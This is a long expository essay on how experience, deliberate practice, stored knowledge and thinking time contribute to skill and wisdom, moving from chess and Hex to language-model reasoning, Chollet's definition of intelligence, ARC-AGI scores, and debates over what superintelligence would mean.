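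The adviser's own actions can also distort what he sees. If he tells a couple that their marriage is unlikely to survive, they may stop trying, and their divorce will seem to prove him right. If one client's career change goes badly, he may stop recommending career changes and never learn that one would have gone well for other clients. Hogarth and colleagues list this as the "hot stove" effect, in which a bad early experience goes uncorrected because the person avoids repeating it. Seeing more clients of the same kind would not fix any of these problems and would mostly make him more confident.

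He gets some quick feedback, since he can see whether a client leaves relieved or upset. This probably makes him better at comforting people. But Kahneman and Klein point out that success with short-term tasks can make professionals overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

The adviser could make his environment kinder by writing down what he expects to happen to each client and contacting all of them a year later. He could also ask what became of people in similar positions who made the other choice, though they may have differed from his clients in ways he cannot see. Hogarth and Soyer tried a more direct remedy in earlier experiments, letting people watch simulated outcomes of a chance process one after another. The participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. That method needs someone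 who already knows the correct odds and can build them into the simulation, and nobody knows the odds for the lawyer.

### What practice explains

Good feedback does little for people who don't use it to correct their mistakes. The Swedish psychologist Anders Ericsson made this central to his theory of expertise. In 1993 he and his colleagues asked violinists at a music academy how much they had practised alone over the years. By the age of 20, the best had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800, and the least accomplished about 4,600.

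Ericsson used the term deliberate practice for work on tasks set by a teacher who knows the student. A music teacher, for example, chooses a passage the student cannot yet play and explains how it should sound. The student plays it, hears how it differs from the sound she wants, and tries again. At the next lesson the teacher points out errors the student missed and sets a new task. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) distinguish this from purposeful practice, in which people work on their own weaknesses without a teacher, and naive practice, which is merely doing the activity, such as a job. On this account, a surgeon could operate for twenty years with hardly any deliberate practice.

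The popular "10,000-hour rule" comes from Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers*, which used the violinists as evidence. Ericsson and Harwell say there is no magic number, and that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours.

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested Ericsson's theory by combining 88 studies with 11,135 participants in total. They squared the correlation between hours of practice and performance to find how much of the variation in performance goes with variation in practice. The table gives the corrected percentages from Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, and the number of participants in the original analysis.

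| Domain | Variation explained by practice | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 1,291 |
| Music | 23% | 1,259 |
| Sports | 20% | 2,633 |
| Education | 5% | 5,631 |
| Professions | 1% | 321 |
| All domains | 14% | 11,135 |

In the original analysis, practice also explained more of the variation in performance when the task was more predictable. It accounted for 24 per cent in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an in-flight emergency. One would expect this pattern from Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

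The figure for professions is weaker evidence against the value of practice than it appears, because it rests on only 321 people. It also concerns differences between people, which are a poor guide to how much practice helps any one of them. If every surgeon trained for the same number of hours, training would explain none of the differences between surgeons, even though none of them could operate without it.

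Ericsson and Harwell object that Macnamara and colleagues counted many activities that were not deliberate practice. After excluding studies that did not meet their criteria, they found that practice explained 29 per cent of the variation, or 61 per cent after correcting for measurement error. The correction more than doubles the estimate, which by the usual formula implies that the reliabilities of the two measures multiply to about .48, as they would if one were .6 and the other .8. Such reliabilities are possible, but the larger estimate depends heavily on them.

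Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson kept changing the definition of deliberate practice. Sometimes he said that a teacher had to design the practice, and sometimes that performers could design it themselves. In an earlier response to the 2014 analysis, he rejected 87 of its 88 studies, including several of his own and some he had previously cited in support of his theory. Ericsson is right that people learn more by correcting mistakes than by repeating them for the same amount of time. But if researchers can decide only afterwards which hours counted, they cannot test how much of the difference in people's skill practice explains.

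Even serious practice produces very different results in different people. In a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, one player reported reaching master level after 3,016 hours of practice and another after 23,608. Faulty memory may explain some of that gap. In the 2014 analysis, practice explained 20 per cent of the variation when people recalled their hours in interviews but only 5 per cent when they or a computer recorded the hours at the time. People may also practise more because they are already good at something and find it rewarding. But memory errors are unlikely to account for an eightfold difference, and the players probably differed in learning efficiency too.

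### Years on the job and simple rules

Studies of doctors directly test whether years in a profession improve performance. In 2005 Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' years in practice relate to the quality of their care. Doctors with more years did worse on every outcome measured in 32 of the evaluations. They did better on at least one outcome, without a later decline, in only two. Most of the evaluations measured knowledge or adherence to recommended treatment, so part of the problem may be that older doctors trained under older recommendations. These measures can also miss skills that long experience might improve, such as noticing that a patient is hiding something. Still, the review is strong evidence against assuming that more senior doctors give better care.

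Another line of research compares experts with simple statistical rules. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted outcomes such as success at college or whether an offender would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65.

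One reason is that people are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then built a formula that imitated how that person had weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

For example, suppose a clinician roughly follows a rule whose predictions correlate .50 with the truth. On some days she is tired or has just seen a striking case, so her judgements correlate only .80 with her own rule. If those lapses are random, her judgements correlate .50 × .80 = .40 with the truth. A formula that applies her rule every time achieves .50 using no information she doesn't have.

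These results are easy to exaggerate. Kahneman and Klein note that the formulas were often wrong too, and that clinicians had not overlooked any obvious sign. The cues were weak, and a formula uses weak cues more consistently than a person can. The studies also don't measure the value of experience directly, because a veteran clinician might predict better than a beginner and still do worse than a formula. A formula also needs many similar cases and a measurable outcome. The quarrel over the dead mother's house has neither, so the research gives no reason to think that a simple rule would advise the brother and sister better than the veteran would.

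### Learning from hardship

Most people face few life crises, and these don't come in order of difficulty. Judith Glück and Susan Bluck developed the MORE Life Experience Model to explain why some people still become wiser through them. In this model, hard events are catalysts, and what a person gains from them depends on five psychological resources. *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* lists these as managing uncertainty and uncontrollability, openness to new perspectives, reflectivity, emotional sensitivity and emotion regulation.

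The family quarrel that the veteran made worse can illustrate these resources. Suppose it began when he pressed his father to change a will, and his sister stopped speaking to him. If he is open, he can take seriously her view that he was greedy. If he is reflective, he keeps thinking about his own part in the quarrel. Emotional sensitivity lets him notice that she was hurt as well as angry, and emotion regulation lets him bear his shame long enough to think about it. He also has to accept that he could not control her response and cannot be sure an apology would have worked. Without these resources, he might conclude only that his sister is unreasonable.

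Glück and Bluck think the resources also affect which challenges people meet and how they handle them at the time. Two people of the same age may therefore have had quite different experiences to learn from, partly because of what they were like beforehand.

The resources make sense as remedies for a wicked environment. The veteran has one case, nothing to compare it with, and a strong motive to misread it. Asking his sister for her side gives him information that the event alone did not. But reflection can also make a false story more elaborate. A man who broods for years on his sister's faults may end up further from the truth than when he began.

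Nic Weststrate and Glück use the term "exploratory processing" for examining a hard event for what it can teach, a kind of reflection that goes with higher wisdom scores. They use "redemptive processing" for coming to see the event as good. Glück's group collected interviews from 94 people, half of whom had been nominated as wise, and some of these interviews show how exploration can end without a happy resolution. A 40-year-old woman described giving up the hope of getting from her mother what her mother could not give. She still disliked the situation, but she had tried to understand her mother's life and had accepted it.

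### What comparisons between people cannot show

Most research on life experience and wisdom is cross-sectional. It compares different people at one time, so it cannot show whether exploratory processing makes people wiser or wise people are more inclined to it. Participants also describe past events as they now remember them, so someone who has become wiser since a crisis may give a wiser account of it, even if she handled it badly and learned little from it.

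Such comparisons are hard to interpret. The psychologist Howard Nusbaum describes preliminary findings from Chicago in *What Psychological and Social Factors Contribute to the Development of Wisdom?*, an essay for Big Questions Online. People with more experience of meditation scored higher on wisdom, and so did people with more experience of ballet, which the researchers had no particular reason to expect. Nusbaum suggests that the self-control needed to keep up either activity may help wisdom to develop. It is just as possible that people who already have self-control are more likely to stay with ballet, in which case the dancing did not make them wiser.

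The evidence that practice causes skill is much stronger, because researchers have observed people improve as they train. In one of Ericsson's early experiments, a college student could at first repeat about 7 random digits. After more than 200 hours of training, he could repeat 79. The comparison is with his own earlier performance, and growing a little older cannot explain so large a gain. A comparable study of wisdom would measure people before a crisis, follow them through it, and test them again years later. Researchers could also randomly assign people to different ways of reflecting on past events. Until they do more of these studies, the MORE model is a plausible account of how people learn from hardship, but the correlations consistent with it do not establish it.

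### What experience has to contain

Developing a skill takes regular cues, feedback, and repeated attempts to correct mistakes. Wisdom probably needs these too, in the parts of life where they are available. For example, people can learn from one conversation to the next whether they have understood why somebody is upset. Feedback on choices such as marriage or a career is late and incomplete, so to learn from these choices people have to look deliberately for what the outcome alone does not show: how the other people involved saw it, what happened to those who chose differently, and how much was luck.

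The cases must also vary in the right ways. Someone who has settled quarrels only among rich families may have learned that a cash payment usually ends them, but this lesson could fail badly in a family that owns only a house. Hogarth and colleagues' distinction between the two settings suggests that where people learn also matters. A mediator who has practised only on strangers' families may be unprepared for a quarrel with her own brother, because she has had little practice managing her own feelings.

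None of this requires a particular number of years, although waiting for outcomes takes time. It does require some concern for the right ends, because a person can learn from feedback whether he got what he wanted, but not whether he should have wanted it. Swindling, for example, is a fairly kind environment in Hogarth's sense, because the swindler usually finds out soon whether the victim will pay and can adjust his story for the next one. He may become an excellent judge of people this way without learning that he should not swindle them.

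## How thinking time and stored knowledge substitute for each other

Stored knowledge and thinking time can partly substitute for each other, and researchers have tried to measure how much. For example, a chess player with forty years of experience may choose a better move than a newcomer when each has ten minutes, but the newcomer might find the same move if she had a week to think.

### Preparation and deliberation

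Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, described this as a trade-off between preparation and deliberation in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Preparation is knowledge that a mind has stored before a problem arises and can use at once. Deliberation is search, in which the mind works out the consequences of one option after another until one looks good enough.

Newell graphed the tradeoff between stored knowledge and search. The vertical axis shows how many rules or patterns an agent has stored, and the horizontal axis shows how many situations it examines before acting. Both scales rise in tenfold steps. Each downward-sloping performance curve connects combinations that perform equally well. An agent can move along a curve by storing less knowledge and searching more, but to perform better it has to reach a higher curve. Because storing knowledge and searching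 both use resources, Newell drew a second set of curves connecting combinations that use the same amount. The best design for a given amount of resources lies where its resource curve touches the highest performance curve.

A human chess master belongs near the upper left of the graph, with tens of thousands of familiar patterns and perhaps a hundred positions examined before a move. HiTech, a program that Hans Berliner's team built in the 1980s, belongs far to the right. It examined well over 100,000 positions a second, or tens of millions in a three-minute move, but had far less knowledge than a master to apply to each one. Giving it more chess knowledge without changing its speed would move it straight up the graph. *Chess and Informatics* records that HiTech beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker in a 1988 match. Denker was in his seventies, so the match shows only roughly which human players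 were on the same curve as HiTech.

*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (1997) points out that, at the extremes, perfect knowledge would make search unnecessary and searching every possibility would make knowledge unnecessary. Neither extreme is feasible in an interesting game, so every real player combines the two.

Deliberation can also produce stored knowledge. Soar, the model of the mind that Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, learns mainly by "chunking", which *Soar (A. Newell et al.)* describes as converting problem-solving into long-term memory. A chess player who works out how to win with a king and pawn against a lone king can remember the method and use it next time without working it out again. Cattell's investment theory makes a similar claim about how children learn long division.

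### What chess players remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud about a position. World-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but they turned to the promising ones much sooner. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, as Gobet recounts in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*.

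William Chase and Herbert Simon looked for the source of this advantage in 1973. They showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood at random, the master did no better than the others. His advantage therefore came from familiarity with chess, since a larger working memory would have helped him with random boards too. (Later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even there.)

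Chase and Simon concluded that a chess master remembers pieces in groups, which they called chunks. A beginner remembers a castled king, a rook and three pawns as five separate pieces, while the master remembers them as one familiar arrangement. A chunk can also bring a plausible move to mind, much as a situation brought a plan to mind for the firefighting commanders Gary Klein studied.

The memory experiment shows that masters have stored a great many patterns, but not that these patterns make them choose better moves. They might have picked up the patterns during years of calculating well. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued in the 1980s that chess skill rests on search, general knowledge and the ability to evaluate positions. When Gobet repeated de Groot's experiment, he found more differences between masters and weaker players than de Groot had. Some supported search as the explanation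 for chess skill, and others supported pattern recognition.

### How much a few minutes are worth

If chess masters rely mainly on recognition, they should play almost as well when they have to play fast. Gobet and Simon tested this in 1996 using matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight members of a national team at once. Kasparov had to divide his time among all the games, while each opponent thought about only one. Across these matches and four added later, his median performance was 2,682 on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

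Kasparov's official rating in those years ran from a little over 2,700 to about 2,800, so he typically lost about 100 points or less. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent, a real but not overwhelming advantage. But Kasparov's results varied a great deal from match to match, and his opponents may have played differently because they were facing the world champion.

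Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst made a more direct comparison in 2003. They studied classical, rapid and blindfold games between top grandmasters. Players had about three minutes a move in classical games and less than thirty seconds in rapid games. Blindfold games had about the same speed as rapid games, but the players could not see the position. The researchers used a strong computer program to find blunders, generally moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the program's choice.

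| Condition | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|
| Classical | 5.02 |
| Rapid | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | 7.63 |

At these rates, a grandmaster would make about 20 blunders in 100 games of 40 moves each at the classical speed and 27 at the rapid one. Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial and concluded that looking ahead matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) studied later tournaments in the same series, and their results strongly supported the finding that less time lowers the quality of play.

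Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, and he argued that such a large cut should have hurt more if skill depended mainly on search. He also objected that blunders are a crude measure, because top players often lose by accumulating small errors, and that a few players might have made most of the blunders.

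Gobet's first argument is weaker than it looks, because players that depend on search can also gain less and less from extra time. Szabo and Szabo (1988) had two connected computers play 6,882 games between copies of one chess program running at different speeds. Combining the results with data from another program, they found that the advantage of better technology shrank rapidly as the machines became more powerful. One might therefore expect a strong player to lose only modestly from hurrying, whether that player relies on search or on stored knowledge. Gobet conceded that nobody could say whether the loss was large without a numerical prediction or figures for weaker players.

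More fundamentally, the experiment could not settle the dispute because, in Chase and Simon's theory, taking time away reduces both search and recognition. A player recognises patterns in the positions she imagines as well as in the one on the board, so with less time she imagines fewer positions and has fewer chances to recognise a pattern. Gobet's computer model of a chess player, SEARCH, shows how closely the two processes can work together. Familiar patterns suggest good moves, which helps the program look further ahead, but they also help it evaluate positions, so it can stop searching sooner.

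The dispute shows that in human chess, knowledge both replaces thinking time and makes it more useful. A master gets more out of thirty seconds than a beginner does, because the master spends them on better moves. People also cannot go far towards the end of Newell's graph where search replaces knowledge, since nobody can examine millions of positions to make up for not knowing chess.

Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* reports on a study of professional tournaments in which faster moves were, on average, better. But players spend longer on positions they find hard, as Silicon Canals points out, and they would make more mistakes in those positions at any speed, so the result doesn't show that players should think less.

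### An exchange rate from Hex

Computers make it possible to vary preparation and deliberation separately. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 neural networks of different sizes for different lengths of time. He then varied how many positions saved versions of the networks searched before each move, from 1 to 512.

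For a game-playing program, computation during training counts as preparation and computation during a game as deliberation. On a 9×9 board, ten times as much training computation allowed a program to play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move. These programs would lie on the same curve on Newell's graph.

As a formula, with *k* standing for a constant that depends on the level of play:

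computation per move = *k* ÷ (training computation)^1.18

The exponent is 1.18 because 10 to the power 1.18 is about 15. Doubling the training therefore cuts the computation needed per move by a factor of about 2.3.

Suppose one program trains with 10¹⁴ operations and needs 1.5 billion operations for each move. A second program trains with ten times as many operations, 10¹⁵, and can play equally well with 100 million operations a move. (These amounts are invented. Only the rate at which training replaces computation per move comes from Jones.) The second program uses an extra 9 × 10¹⁴ operations in training and saves 1.4 billion on every move, so it makes up the difference after about 640,000 moves, or roughly 21,000 games if it makes 30 moves a game. The extra training reduces total computation for a program that thousands of people will play against, but for a single match, thinking longer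 would take fewer operations.

Jones had expected thinking during a game to take much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a program choosing a move has to solve only the position in front of it, while training has to prepare it for every position it might meet. Similarly, a student can learn a whole subject before an open-book exam or look up only what she needs during it. Which is less work depends on how many exams she will take.

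### Where the exchange stops

Even in Hex, this exchange has limits at both ends. A program that considers only one position before moving cannot search any less, so more training can no longer save it time. At the other end, a network's rating rises with more search but then levels off, and within the range Jones tested, a poorly trained network could not reach perfect play by searching more.

The rate may not hold in other games either. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted similar curves to the simpler games Connect Four and Pentago. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the programs that mastered Go and chess, fell well below the level those curves predicted. Either the curves do not apply to larger games, or the two programs could have played better after the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger. But larger networks need more computation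 for each position they examine, which is a serious drawback in timed games.

Search also requires foreseeing what an action will lead to and recognising a good result. The rules of Hex make both possible. In the quarrel over the dead mother's house, the newcomer would have to ask what the mother had promised the sister. She could think for a year without discovering it, because nothing she knows implies it. She also can't test a settlement in her head, as a chess player tests a move, unless she already knows a good deal about how angry siblings behave. For problems like this, thinking time can replace only the part of the veteran's knowledge that the newcomer could have worked out from her own.

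*Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) draws on Newell and Simon's theory that solving a problem means searching for a path from a starting state to a goal, using a set of permitted steps. How a person describes the problem determines which steps they will consider. The newcomer treated the quarrel as a matter of dividing money, so searching longer would only have found her a better way to divide it.

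### Longer thinking in language models

Thinking time can also substitute for stored knowledge outside board games, in reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Snell and colleagues (2024) had already measured a similar trade-off in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They gave a language model extra computation to try several solutions to mathematics problems and to revise and check them. On problems where the model already had some success, this could work better than using a model 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, extra thinking helped little, and more training was the better use of computation. One would expect this pattern if knowledge guides the search.

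Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, lengthened a model's thinking by adding the word "Wait" to its text whenever it was about to stop, which often led it to check its work. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 50 to 57 per cent, then levelled off. The set has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to two more correct answers.

More thinking can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues gave models simple questions that contained distractions. One question asks how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but also mentions a probability that the apple is a certain variety. Some models made more mistakes when they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant detail. A Hex program can discard a bad line of play when its search shows that the line loses, but a model reasoning about an ordinary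 question often has no such signal and may build on its mistake.

These experiments confirm that thinking time and knowledge can replace each other outside games. They do not establish a general rate, because how much of one replaces the other depends on how difficult the problem is and how easily the model can check its work. Mathematics, like Hex, is relatively easy to check, since a wrong proof contains a step that somebody can find, but advice to a family is much harder.

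### Intelligence as learning efficiency

Newell's graph shows what an agent can do with its knowledge and time, but not how much experience it needed to acquire that knowledge. Jones's Hex programs reached perfect play on the nine-by-nine board through training runs that used up to two billion samples of play. A person who saw one sample every second, day and night, would need more than sixty years to see that many, yet people learn to play Hex decently in a few evenings.

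François Chollet, a French AI researcher, made this difference central to his definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because a designer can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or enough training. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, and his formula combines five things:

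- The scope is the range of tasks under consideration.
- Skill is how well the system ends up performing each task.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in which it must perform differ from those in which it learned.
- Priors are what the system knows, or has built into it, before it starts learning the task.
- Experience is what it meets while learning.

In simplified form, the formula is:

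intelligence = average over all tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) states the same idea in words, as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

Two chess beginners might reach the same standard, one after 200 games and the other after 2,000. If each started with useful knowledge worth 100 games, their totals are 300 and 2,100, and the first learned seven times as efficiently. But if the first had started with knowledge worth 2,000 games from years of playing shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, her total would be 2,200, and she would be slightly less efficient than the second.

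The example is easy to calculate only because it measures everything in games. Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method exists for finding that program, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a person or a large AI system. The formula is more useful as a reminder of what to control for when comparing learners.

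The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. A physicist who has stopped learning new subjects but can still solve hard problems in her own seems intelligent, yet Chollet's formula counts only how efficiently she learned in the past. His definition captures learning efficiency well but leaves out much of what people mean when they call somebody intelligent.

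### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet also designed a test, the first in a series now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles resemble the dot puzzle used to test fluid intelligence, but each has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

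*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, reports that most AI systems scored below 20 per cent on the first version for five years. The winner of a 2024 competition that limited computing power reached 55.5 per cent. A harder second version followed, and the 2025 winner scored 24 per cent on it. The best systems of that year proposed a solution, checked it and tried again until a solution passed. This is deliberation in Newell's sense, so a high score on these puzzles can reflect extensive search as well as efficient learning. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified a score of 97.5 per cent on the first version for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

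The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If people finish a level in 40 actions and an AI system takes 400, the system has solved the level but learned it inefficiently. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), this efficiency in actions reflects efficiency in learning and should allow the first formal comparison between people and machines.

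People can solve all the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. At its release, the best of the leading AI models scored about 0.5 per cent, and *ARC-AGI-3* called it the only benchmark of its kind that AI had not yet saturated. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 30.16 per cent. In September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

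The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its actions, and manages what it can see of its earlier moves. The foundation uses its standard harness for models from every company, and it uses the resulting score of 62.7 per cent to compare Astra with other models. The other harness used features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's context, which is the text it has in view as it works. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, since the model also did well with the standard harness.

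Which score is fairer depends on what it is meant to measure. A person playing the games remembers what she tried ten minutes ago, so it seems reasonable to let a model keep track of its earlier moves, and a user who runs the model with those features benefits from them. But if engineers designed the features with games like these in mind, their foresight counts among the priors in Chollet's formula, and the score with those features overstates what the model learned on its own.

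Training raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The test counts the actions a system takes in each new game, but not the experience it had before the game began. Fewer actions indicate better learning only if the players start with similar knowledge. The designers tried to ensure this by building the games around basic knowledge that everyone has. However, *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that earlier versions became vulnerable as developers trained systems on material aimed at them, and practice on thousands of similar games could weaken the third version too. The rise from about 0.5 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months is strong evidence that the systems became much better at unfamiliar games of this type. It is not clear how much of the improvement came from more efficient learning and how much from better preparation.

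*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a broader objection, that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The objection is weaker against the third version than against the grids, because the games reward exploration and planning, which matter in many kinds of work. But unlike the quarrel over the house, each game has a goal that its designers fixed in advance, and players see the results of their actions at once.

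## What it means for one agent to out-think another

Two players of ARC-AGI-3 are easy to compare because each game has a fixed goal and a count of actions. Most claims that one mind is smarter than another come without a task or a score. For example, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning from Meta's chief AI officer about a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", but nobody could check that number without first deciding what to measure.

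### Task, time and information

A claim that one agent out-thinks another is incomplete without the task and the time and information each agent had, which need not be the same for both. The claim also has to be about average results, because a weak chess player sometimes beats a strong one.

The table gives the likely winner in several versions of the problems that the newcomer and the veteran faced.

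| Task | Time and information | Likely to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the result about six people | One hour, new to both | Newcomer |
| Prove the same result | Five minutes, veteran learned it at school | Veteran |
| Choose a chess move | Ten minutes each | Veteran |
| Choose a chess move | A week for her, ten minutes for him | Unclear |
| Divide the value of the house by an agreed rule | One hour, all figures supplied | Newcomer |
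| Advise the brother and sister | One evening, free to ask questions | Probably the veteran |

When each of two agents is better at some tasks, anyone who calls one of them smarter overall has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a newcomer scores 9 for proofs and 3 for chess, while a veteran scores 5 and 8. If both tasks count equally, the veteran has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. If proofs count twice as much as chess, the newcomer leads by 7 to 6.

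One agent is clearly smarter than another if it does better on every task anyone cares about, because it then comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. The technology writer Kevin Kelly therefore goes too far when he infers from the many dimensions of intelligence that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. His point does apply to systems that do better than humans on some tasks and worse on others, as every AI system so far has done.

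In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman", asking how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She is right that winning at a task does not make a system more than human. But a chess program still out-thinks every grandmaster at chess, whether or not it has any of those qualities.

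Anyone comparing two agents must also specify which tools each may use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense of the word, more "intelligent" than people acting with its help. This is trivially true, since a person can always copy the AI's answer, so the more interesting question is whether the person adds anything. A strong chess player probably adds little to a modern chess program, but a family mediator who knows the brother and sister in a dispute could add a good deal to a language model's advice.

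### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways of out-thinking people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a way that speed does not explain.

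Speed alone could have large effects. A mind running 10,000 times faster than ours would experience a day as about 27 years. Bostrom imagines such a mind watching somebody drop a teacup. A fall of 80 centimetres takes about 0.4 seconds, which would seem to last more than an hour. But the mind's speed would be of limited use when it had to wait for outside events, such as the cup landing or a court issuing a ruling.

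The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that speed was enough. In a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Most people would guess not. The dog would never prove anything about groups of six people, for example, because it has no way of representing the problem.

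Adding more minds has a similar limit. Suppose each person who attempts the six-person proof independently has a 1 per cent chance of thinking to single out Ann. The chance that at least one of 100 people thinks of it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and with 500 people it exceeds 99 per cent. A thousand dogs would still fail, because none of them has any chance of thinking of it. Large groups also do best when they can divide the work and recognise a good answer. Between them, a hundred advisers might propose the right settlement for the house but be unable to agree on which one it was.

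Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence rests mainly on the comparison with animals. If human brains can do things that no number of chimpanzees could, a better mind might do things that no number of humans could. He adds that the three kinds of superintelligence might eventually end up with the same abilities, since any of them could design the others, but they would differ in what they could do directly. Vinge's dog example makes differences in quality easy to believe in, but it does not show that any exist above the human level.

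### Whether human minds are universal

The physicist David Deutsch argues that there are none. He set out the case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and the novelist Greg Egan has defended a similar view. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. The laws of physics are computable, so whatever a brain or an alien mind does, a universal computer could do too.
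3. Human minds are universal, both in being able to follow any program and in being able to understand any explanation.
4. So no other mind could understand something that people could never understand, and minds at or above the human level can differ only in speed and memory.

Egan points out that his 1988 Amiga could run any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. He suspects that people could likewise follow whatever a billion-year-old civilisation had to tell them, given enough time and a very large notebook. On this view, Vinge's dog is not a counterexample, because dogs never reached the threshold of universality. Humans have reached it, so other minds could surpass them only in speed and storage.

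Egan made one large exception for his old computer, which was responding to events in real time. Suppose a computer takes 10¹⁵ elementary steps to reach an answer, which is not unusual for a large language model. A person who carried out one step a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years. Universality guarantees that she would eventually reach the answer, but that doesn't help her if she has to act within ten minutes.

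The ability to carry out a program also doesn't guarantee the ability to find it. A proof 100 symbols long, in an alphabet of 50 symbols, is one of about 10¹⁷⁰ possible strings. Anyone could in principle write out all of them, but a good mathematician reliably tries promising ones first. Few people would describe that advantage as speed, even though a slower search would eventually reach the same proof. Deutsch can reply that good search methods are knowledge, which others can learn. That seems right for many methods, but a mind that has them today still differs in a real way from one that doesn't.

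The argument is weakest where it moves from following a program to understanding an explanation. A clerk could work through every step of a program that proves a theorem and have no idea what the theorem means. Deutsch answers that understanding comes from explanations, which compress many details into a few ideas, and that people can invent new concepts and record what they cannot remember. Relativity and quantum theory are encouraging examples, since nobody evolved to grasp either. But this is an inference from past success, and there is no theorem about universal explainers like the one computer science has about universal computers.

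The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that there are probably things human minds cannot understand, because they are a product of evolution, as other animals' minds are. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of that thing. A monkey's mind is closed to electrons, for example, and McGinn suggests that human minds are closed to the link between brain and consciousness.

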